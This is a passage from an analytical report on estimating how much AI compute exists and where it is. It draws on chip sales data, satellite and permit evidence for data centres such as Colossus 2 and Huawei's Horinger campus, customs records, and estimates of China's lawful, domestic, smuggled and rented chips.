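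Epoch AI leaves scrapped chips in its totals, but this makes less difference. It thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, and in modelling CoreWeave it assumes that the company retired half of its 2022 fleet during 2023. Chips sold in 2022 make up only about 1.4% of the 20 million H100e in its data, and removing every chip sold before 2024 would cut the total by about 8%. These shares are small because sales have grown fast. In an earlier study of Nvidia's chips alone, whose total compute had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, Epoch AI found that older generations tend to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. If sales levelled off, retirements would soon matter much more.

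The effect of relying on paid research is harder to quantify. SemiAnalysis alone supplied evidence for Hopper prices, Blackwell rack prices, the hyperscalers' discount, Huawei's output and the timing of Amazon's deliveries. If the firm has a consistent bias, it would affect all of these inputs at once, but in a simulation that draws each input separately, such errors tend to offset one another. Epoch AI relies on a single set of Omdia estimates from 2024 for the ownership of AMD's chips. Those estimates gave Meta about half of the supply of AMD's main AI chip, but Epoch AI was unsure of them, so it let Meta's share in 2025 range from 30% to 60%.

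Press reports can be wrong by larger amounts. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Chips usually cost less than $50,000 each, including networking, so 400,000 would cost about $20 billion. Epoch AI suspects that the $40 billion figure covered a later expansion or other equipment. It could spot the problem because the article gave both a price and a quantity, but most reports give only one.

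## Direct observation of clusters and data centres

Data centres offer some evidence of where AI chips went and whether anyone has switched them on, which chip sales don't show. A large AI data centre takes months or years to build, usually needs permits, and can draw as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can follow much of this without the owner's help. Some researchers collect public reports of as many clusters as they can find, while others study individual sites closely.

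### Lists built from public reports

A cluster is a large group of AI chips on one campus. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 501 leading clusters from 2019 to 2025 and 225 older ones. They ran web searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to identify the clusters mentioned in the resulting articles, and added systems from existing lists of supercomputers. They then searched by hand for each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date. A cluster qualified if it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest one known when it began operating.

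This work grew into Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that it covered 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster capacity in early 2025, and Federal Reserve staff gave the same range in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The dataset is now out of date, and Epoch AI has deprecated it in favour of its newer data-centre explorer. The 10–20% figure shouldn't be applied to today's stock, because the world's total compute roughly tripled during 2025.

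A list like this mostly includes clusters that their owners publicise. Pilz and colleagues' list covered 43% of Meta's compute but only 10% of Amazon's cloud and none of Apple's. It included at least a fifth of all H100s but less than 4% of TPUs, so it badly understates the holdings of Google, the largest owner according to the sales data. It also probably captures training better than inference, since it included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, although it covered only about 10% of all AI chip performance.

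Coverage of China is worse. The dataset included only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale there, though it captured 10–20% of an outside estimate of China's total compute. The Federal Reserve note treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned capacity. In its data, Chinese capacity grew 3% between December 2024 and July 2025, while American capacity grew 52%. Some of that difference may be real, but missing Chinese records would also produce it.

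The public version omits the names and source links of Chinese clusters and rounds all their numbers to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Epoch AI did this to protect its sources and make owners less likely to remove information, after reports that Chinese organisations had become less open because American think tanks were writing about them. It may show the full records to trusted researchers, but nobody else can check a Chinese entry against its source.

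### Studying one site at a time

The data-centre explorer has fewer entries but much more detail on each. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then look for it in satellite images. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. Unlike warehouses, AI data centres have rows of cooling units with fans beside the buildings or on their roofs, backup generators along the walls, and usually an electrical substation nearby.

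Permits contain some information that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. The backup power is often enough to run the whole site, but at some of the largest AI data centres it is far less. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The amount of this information available online varies between local governments, and varies much more between countries.

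The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images provide an independent check on company statements and permits, and could help verify future international agreements on AI. Its author worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study isn't independent confirmation of Epoch AI's estimates.

### From power to chips

Most owners don't publish the number of chips at a site, so researchers estimate it from electricity. Total facility power covers everything on the site, including cooling and lighting. IT power covers the computing equipment alone. The ratio between them is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

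$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{facility power}}{\text{PUE} \times \text{watts per installed chip}}$$

Epoch AI uses the ratio at peak capacity, by default 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators. The power per installed chip is higher than the chip's own rating. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the server's processors, memory and other parts raises this to about 1,270 watts. Equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, adds another 14%, for a total of about 1,450 watts.

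Stargate Abilene is a Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI found six estimates of its facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147 megawatts. Dividing that by a PUE of 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power per building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the explorer, shows the campus adding 100,800 B300s and 206 megawatts on November 1, 2026, or about 2,040 watts per chip. At that rate, one building would hold about 51,500 B300s.

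The table shows how the answer would change if the same building held other chips. The wattages for the TPUv7 and Huawei's Ascend 910C are worked out from Epoch AI's figures for sites that use those chips.

| Chip assumed | Watts per installed chip | Chips in 105 MW | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv7 | 1,670 | 62,900 | 2.33 | 147,000 |
| B300 | 2,040 | 51,500 | 2.53 | 130,000 |
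| H100 | 1,450 | 72,400 | 1 | 72,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,540 | 68,200 | 0.76 | 52,000 |

The number of chips varies by a factor of 1.4, about as much as the six power estimates do, but the amount of compute varies by a factor of 2.8. An analyst who measures a building's power perfectly can therefore still be far wrong about its compute.

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, in eastern China, by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Its power estimate barely changed, falling from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch had assumed that every chip was an Ascend 910C. It now estimates a mix that includes about 84,000 of Nvidia's much weaker H20s, so its compute estimate fell even though its estimate of the number of chips rose.

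Data centres can also rank differently by power than by compute. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's main Project Rainier campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 1,037 megawatts to 946. But New Carlisle had about a quarter less compute, because Amazon's Trainium chips do fewer operations per watt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2.

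When the chips are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from the owner and the date, using its data on which companies hold which chips. For xAI and Amazon, that data comes partly from data centres, so Epoch AI uses only the parts that came from other evidence to avoid circular reasoning.

### Measuring power from the roof

When facility power is also unknown, as it often is, Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. It uses a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate cooling capacity from the type, number and size of the fans. It then allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies.

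At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate was 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the standard conversion.

Epoch AI's model estimates a data centre's IT power from its cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects any one estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A cooling unit can handle anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that estimate, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference figures.

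Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside.

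Colossus 2 is a better test because its owner later published figures. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis in September, reported that the site had 119 chillers in August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, or roughly 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also estimates 200 megawatts. SpaceX's share-offering filing later described the first cluster there as about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Both estimates were within about 5% of the company's power figure, though the analysts weren't working from images alone, since Elon Musk had been posting about the site.

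### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to assess because the company has published far less about it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because its buildings have few or no cooling towers, and AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as ordinary servers. This left four finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. Using the cooling model, they estimated the IT power of these four buildings at 286 megawatts.

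Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fan blades had coloured "ghosts", which appear around moving blades because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI dates the start of operations to June 2025 at the first building, May 2026 at the second and August 2026 at the third. The fourth showed no sign of activity. A local government notice put the filing that marked the fourth building's completion at around September 23, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

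Leaving out the fourth building reduces the total to about 225 megawatts. Epoch AI then multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of server racks occupied in the wider Horinger development area, to get 170 megawatts. If Huawei fills its racks faster than its neighbours do, this adjustment lowers the total too much.

No outsider has seen the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their types and numbers from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100e (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). As a check, they calculated that the site would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs available by August, which they considered plausible. But the check uses the same sales estimates, and analysts disagree about those, as the earlier comparison of Huawei forecasts showed.

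Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e. Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100e was 7% of that, or between 3% and 13% if only the uncertainty in Horinger's estimate is counted. Colossus 2 had about 5.6 times as much IT power, and its chips provided about 2.5 times as much compute per watt. Even if Huawei's chips had matched Nvidia's in compute per watt, Horinger would have had only 18% of the compute of Colossus 2.

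By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger from 7% to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a fifth AI building should open with newer Ascend chips. That would be about 8% of the 1,824,000 H100e it had projected for Colossus 2 a year earlier.

This compares only two sites, so it doesn't show China's share of anything. Cottier and Bye searched widely for Chinese AI data centres and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One was Wuhu, although Epoch AI had cut its current estimate for Wuhu six days earlier, leaving it well below Horinger's. If 81,000 H100e is near the top of the range in China, most Chinese compute must be in many smaller sites, which are harder to find.

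### What images miss

Direct observation is best for finding large new sites and dating their construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse for counting cooling fans, but they are taken often enough to show when builders clear land or finish a roof. Epoch AI's dated site estimates also show that the capacity of the largest single data centre at any given time has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

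Forecasts from the same evidence have been less reliable. When Epoch AI launched the explorer in late 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to do so in May. Epoch AI later estimated that Colossus 2 reached one gigawatt between April and June. Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power at the end of November, so its facility power was probably still below one gigawatt.

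It is hard to tell from images who is using a site. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX data centre with 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The June image showed no major changes since February apart from some solar panels. Epoch AI knows about the new user because the companies announced the deal. Where there is no announcement, it sometimes has to guess. In October it changed the listed chip owner at a large Chinese site from VNET, a data-centre company, to ByteDance, and marked the new entry as speculative.

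Training and inference look the same in overhead images, since both need power and produce heat. Cooling capacity also doesn't show how heavily the chips are being used. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity, and a site can run many jobs for several users at once. Developers' own statements about their power capacity help resolve some of this uncertainty.

### If inference moves to smaller sites

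The explorer includes American sites only if they have at least roughly 100 megawatts of planned IT power, and its threshold is lower abroad. Smaller data centres attract less news coverage and are much harder to find. They could easily host inference, because a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can serve a trillion-parameter model on about 150 kilowatts, and separate copies of a model don't need fast links to one another.

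If a company split one gigawatt of IT power across twenty 50-megawatt sites instead of building one campus, each site would hold about 24,500 B300s. Together the sites would have about 1.2 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 had in the summer of 2026, but no single site would meet the American threshold. Analysts would have to locate all twenty, buy images of each and search the permits of up to twenty local governments. Some of the chips might be in buildings that several companies share, where the cooling equipment shows only the combined load.

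It isn't clear that companies will build smaller data centres near their users. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to cross the globe, so most services gain little from being nearby. Cheap and plentiful power matters more, and builders have gone to the Midwest and the South for it, where they are putting up huge campuses. A shortage of grid connections could still lead companies to build smaller sites, because 50 megawatts is easier to find in one place than a thousand.

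A move to smaller sites would weaken the evidence about where chips are and who uses them much more than the evidence about how many exist, because sales figures would still count them. It would also widen the gap between chips sold and chips seen at known sites, but a wider gap wouldn't prove that inference had spread out, because chips waiting in warehouses would have the same effect.

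## Customs records and production: chips by country

Customs records can cover chips in small buildings that nobody has noticed, because in most countries those chips had to be imported. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so chips used elsewhere have to leave the island. Customs declarations list each shipment's contents, value and destination, and governments publish the totals, often monthly. Researchers can use these totals to estimate how many chips each country has without help from the owners. The main exception is China, which makes some of its own chips, and those don't appear in import records.

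### What customs records leave out

No customs product code is specific to AI chips. An Nvidia GPU can be recorded under the same code as an office computer's processor, and an AI server under the same code as an ordinary server. World Trade Atlas, an online guide to trade statistics, groups several codes as "AI-related" but warns that they cover all chips, computers and parts. Federal Reserve staff also chart AI-related imports. Their world total was already about $24 billion a month in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so most of it must have been ordinary computing equipment.

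Average prices help to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones in customs records. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), divided the value of servers in Indonesian and Malaysian trade by their number and got averages of $350,000 to $450,000. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server $400,000, an average of $350,000 would mean that about 87% of the servers were AI servers and that they made up more than 99% of the total value. The method is less reliable if some exporters declare a whole rack as one unit and others declare each server separately.

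Trade statistics for chips also leave out those already built into other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates the size of this gap for American trade in chips of every kind. Companies sold $627 billion of chips worldwide in 2024. Miller assumes that the United States used a quarter of them, or about $156 billion, because it has about a quarter of the world's economic output. American factories made about $68 billion worth, and recorded chip imports were $40 billion. The remaining $50 billion or so arrived inside phones, computers, cars and other goods, which customs officials recorded under those products' own categories.

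The hidden amount may be larger still, because Miller adds production to imports without subtracting exports, which the same paper puts at $44 billion for American chips in 2023. Some of those chips go abroad for packaging and come back, so Miller counts them twice, as production and as imports. Subtracting exports would raise the hidden amount to about $90 billion, though the figure for total American use is only a rough guess. Many AI chips also reach the United States inside servers, so an analyst who looked only at chip imports would miss them.

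Customs records can also overstate a place's computing power, as they do for Hong Kong. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* reports that Hong Kong received 20.2% of the world's processor imports in 2023, mainland China 17.3% and the United States 4.9%. Hong Kong's share is larger than its computing power would suggest because it is a trading hub that sends much of what it receives elsewhere. Each further shipment counts as a new export, which is one reason world chip exports came to about $800 billion in 2023, more than the value of all chips sold the following year.

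Subtracting exports from imports removes only part of the double counting. Suppose Taiwan sends $6 billion of AI chips to Mexico, where factories build them into servers worth $8 billion and ship those to the United States. World imports then total $14 billion. Mexico's imports minus its exports are negative $2 billion, because the servers are worth more than the chips inside them. To locate the chips, an analyst has to convert each shipment into chips or compute before subtracting.

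Governments also differ in which country they record for a shipment. Nanos and colleagues explain that Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese chip that travels through Malaysia to China is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The database that World Trade Atlas uses has no separate row for Taiwan and includes it in "Other Asia".

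### From shipments to national shares

Epoch AI introduced its AI Chip Imports explorer on October 27, 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes it as an open database that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The problems above largely dictate how such an estimate has to work:

1. Start with Taiwan, because almost the whole supply of advanced chips passes through it.
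2. Follow the shipments through the countries that assemble servers, and subtract what each country sends on.
3. Convert the value of the shipments into compute, using prices and the mix of chips on sale.
4. Add the chips that a country makes and keeps, which matters mainly for China.
5. Divide each country's amount by the world total.

For country $c$, with every quantity in H100e,

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{\text{imports}_c - \text{re-exports}_c + \text{domestic output}_c}{\text{world total}}$$

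The third step uses the same uncertain prices as the sales estimates, so an error in the price of a B300 could affect both. The customs records are independent evidence of how chips are divided between countries, but weaker evidence of how many chips exist.

Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself. All other countries combined have about 18%. The five hyperscalers own almost the same share as the United States holds, 71%, but this is a coincidence. Those companies have data centres abroad, and other companies own chips in the United States.

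A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the US share of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%, and China's share of the world's chips by number at about 18%. The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its other details are worth checking.

A US share of 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 is arithmetically consistent with a US share of 72% of the total. At recent growth rates, sales in that half-year would have added about 13 million H100e to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The United States would then have needed about 68% of the earlier compute to reach 72% overall. A rise from 68% to 78% is large but believable, since the biggest known data centres under construction are American.

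The figure for China's share by number also looks reasonable. If 18% of the chips provide 10% of the compute, the average chip in China has about half the compute of the average chip elsewhere:

$$\frac{10/18}{90/82} \approx 0.51$$

何 attributes the difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker models. Chip-by-chip estimates of Chinese companies' purchases support this.

### What China bought lawfully

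US export rules have changed several times, and Nvidia has designed new chips to comply with them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates China's legal chip purchases under each set of rules, based largely on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Period | Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Nvidia A100 and AMD MI250X | 201,000 | 63,000 |
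| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | AMD MI308X | 33,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100, so Chinese companies lost little. A year later the United States tightened the limit on arithmetic to cover these chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory.

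ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. Nvidia designed the later chips for China, so it is easier to estimate how many went there.

H20s make up about three-quarters of the chips in the table but less than half of the compute. Their share of compute understates their value for inference, since ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100, the lawful stock would equal about 1.7 million H100s for inference, nearly four times the figure in H100e. China's share of the world's inference capacity could therefore be quite different from its share of compute, though the newest Nvidia racks, few of which are lawfully in China, reduce its share of inference capacity.

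### The H200s that mostly didn't arrive

In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales to China of the H200, which counts as one H100e. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the rule for these sales could permit exports of up to a million chips, nearly all of them H200s. That would have tripled China's legal imports.

Far fewer have reached the mainland. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated in November that only about 40,000 had entered. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. According to the same report, several big Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each, which fits Grunewald's estimate.

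Because of the stockpile, China's chip count depends on how "China" is defined. Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse have been exported to Chinese territory by one definition, but no mainland company can run anything on them. 600,000 H200s would be about 1.5% of a world total of around 40 million H100e.

The market-research firm IDC has a much higher figure for Nvidia. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of Reuters' reporting on IDC's data, says Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators to China in the first half of 2026. IDC may have counted chips when they reached Hong Kong, and it may have included weaker Nvidia cards that the H100e estimates leave out.

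The previous year's figure suggests that the count includes weaker cards. The 678,000 was 44% lower than a year earlier, so IDC must have counted about 1.2 million Nvidia chips in the first half of 2025. That is about 80% of all the H20s Nvidia ever sold in China, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and lawful H20 sales stopped that April, so IDC probably counts more kinds of chip. The mix of chips greatly affects total compute, since 678,000 H200s would be 678,000 H100e, while the same number of H20s would be only about 100,000.

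### What China makes

ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of its 910Cs, which together equal about 701,000 H100e. Nine smaller designers add about 204,000 H100e. Among these, Alibaba's T-Head accounts for the most chips, an estimated 470,000, but they are so weak that they equal only 70,500 H100e. The total for domestic chips is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The interval doesn't account for ChinaTalk's doubts about whether the chips perform as well as their specifications suggest.

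According to IDC figures reported by AdValorem, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, and all suppliers together shipped 2.008 million in China. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market. By late November, the Chinese financial news report *AI芯片行业* (中金在线, 2026) put their share above 60%.

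China's domestic output looks much smaller next to Nvidia's worldwide output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The IDC count roughly fits the 2026 estimate. If all 572,000 Huawei chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 435,000 H100e. Nvidia would have sold about 8.5 million H100e in the same six months if its sales had kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year from autumn 2025. Huawei's total would be about 5% of Nvidia's, and it would be below 4% if some of the chips were weaker Ascends instead of 910Cs.

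IFP implies a lower figure for the whole country. After adjusting for computing power, it put a million chips, mostly H200s, at about four times what China could manufacture in the year, which suggests domestic output of about 250,000 H100e. Huawei's shipments alone would pass that in half a year. Part of the difference may arise because IFP's figure covers manufacturing rather than shipments, and chips that Huawei ships in 2026 can contain dies made in earlier years. But the two estimates are too far apart to treat either as settled.

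Demand doesn't seem to be what limits Huawei's chip shipments. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs at a single site in Inner Mongolia. That is more than a quarter of the number of chips Huawei shipped within China in the first half of the year.

### The official Chinese figure

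The Chinese government measures capacity in operations per second rather than chips. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (1,590 exaFLOPS, or 1,590 billion billion operations per second).

The conversion to H100e depends on whether those are 8-bit or 16-bit operations, because an H100 does only about half as many per second at 16 bits:

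$$\frac{1{,}590 \times 10^{18}}{1{,}979 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.8\ \text{million} \qquad \frac{1{,}590 \times 10^{18}}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.6\ \text{million}$$

Chinese statistics on AI computing commonly use 16-bit operations, so 1.6 million is probably the better reading. This official figure is between ChinaTalk's total for lawful imports and domestic chips, 1.37 million H100e, and the 1.82 million it reaches by adding its median estimate of smuggled chips. The official figure is useful support because it comes from the country that received the chips, though it may include older hardware that the other estimates leave out.

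Hart reports a government target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030. At 16-bit precision, that would be about 10 million H100 equivalents, or half of what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

### Why one estimate is 5% and another 10%

Chinese companies owned "just over 5%" of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's ownership data, half their share in the imports data. The ownership figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes smuggled ones. Adding smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers closes most of the gap. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's estimates for the other two groups, and a world total of 20 million H100e.

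| | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, by Epoch AI's ownership count | about 1,050,000 | 5.3% |
| Smaller Chinese designers | 204,000 | 1.0% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| In China | about 1,910,000 | 9.6% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 5.1% |
| Available to Chinese companies | about 2,940,000 | 14.7% |

Smuggled chips account for about three-quarters of the difference between 5.3% and 9.6%, and smaller designers account for the rest. The total is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's compute. But Epoch AI's interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put the share in China between about 8% and 14%.

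The ownership figure stops at the end of 2025, while the imports data run at least to mid-2026, but this explains little of the difference between them. IDC's figure for Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026 comes to about 5% to 9% of the world's new compute, depending on which Nvidia chips IDC counted. Including a period like that would leave China's overall share about the same or lower it slightly.

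The customs figure appears to include many smuggled chips. Without them, the same sources give only about 6–7%, and reaching 10% would require an error of more than 600,000 H100e. Chinese import records could capture smuggled chips because a shipment that breaks American law doesn't necessarily break Chinese law, so the importer may declare it. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chips that nobody declared on arrival would still be missing. Epoch AI's summary of the explorer mentions China's own production but not smuggling, so the inclusion of smuggled chips remains an inference from the numbers.

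### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries. Grunewald says this is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The US government issued a new interim export rule on November 19, 2026, but two weeks later Nanos and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

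Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example of how a chip's location, owner and user can differ. According to Grunewald's summary of press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, put servers in Southeast Asian data centres, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Customs data would assign those chips to the countries where they are installed, and ownership data would assign them to a small cloud company in the "Other" category. Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so Megaspeed may not be fully independent of Alibaba. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which Megaspeed denies.

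Estimates of the total amount rented are very uncertain. ChinaTalk gives a median of 1,026,000 H100e, with an interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and reported clusters, with a range for each. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, are reported to have. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, for which the evidence is necessarily thin. It asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

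*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates an upper and a lower bound instead of using the multiplier. The upper bound is all the cloud compute available for commercial rent, and the lower bound is what China is known to rent. This range is easier to defend than a single estimate, but the true figure could be almost anywhere within it, because most of the world's rentable chips have no Chinese customer and many Chinese rentals are never announced.

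ChinaTalk's total for China, including rented chips, is 2.8 million H100e, with an interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article based its estimate on what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two estimates were compared only after both were finished, so their agreement is evidence, but with an interval this wide the two medians could easily be this close by chance. Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of the ChinaTalk total, while Grunewald puts them at almost half.

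It is less clear what Chinese companies can do with the compute they rent. Long-distance delays seem unlikely to prevent large training runs on a cluster in one place, because the chips exchange data with each other and the engineers in China only need to start the job and collect the model. ChinaTalk argues that these delays probably do rule out large training runs, but a reader objected for the same reason and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Those restrictions would also limit inference for customers in China, so some of the rented compute may serve users elsewhere.

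Rented chips are easier to lose than chips in China, because a supplier can refuse to renew the rental or a government can change the law. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put related loans on hold. If this continues, estimates of rented compute from earlier in 2026 may soon be too high.

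### The rest of the world

The 18% of compute outside the United States and China would be about 6 million H100e in mid-2026, based on the same rough world total of 33 million. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone had about a quarter of that 6 million by November. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which were leaders in traditional supercomputing, now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

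Customs data are unreliable for countries with very few chips. A dozen AI servers are hard to detect among a year's imports of ordinary ones, so an estimate near zero could mean a small national cluster or no AI chips at all. The estimate is also a poor measure of how much people there use AI, because a company in a country without AI chips can rent them from a data centre abroad. However, that country's government would have no AI chips within its jurisdiction to inspect, regulate or reserve for local use.

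A government doesn't control chips just because they are on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the parts of the AI supply chain that belong to a country's companies with those located on its soil. Swiss companies are linked to nine parts of the chain, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one part, while four take place in Vietnam. A country that hosts foreign-owned data centres is in Vietnam's position. It can regulate the buildings and their power supply, but a company abroad decides who may use the chips.

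## Court cases, market reports and trade gaps: smuggled chips

Researchers try to count smuggled chips using criminal cases, journalists' interviews with sellers, and mismatches between countries' trade figures, because sales data and customs records don't directly show which chips were smuggled.

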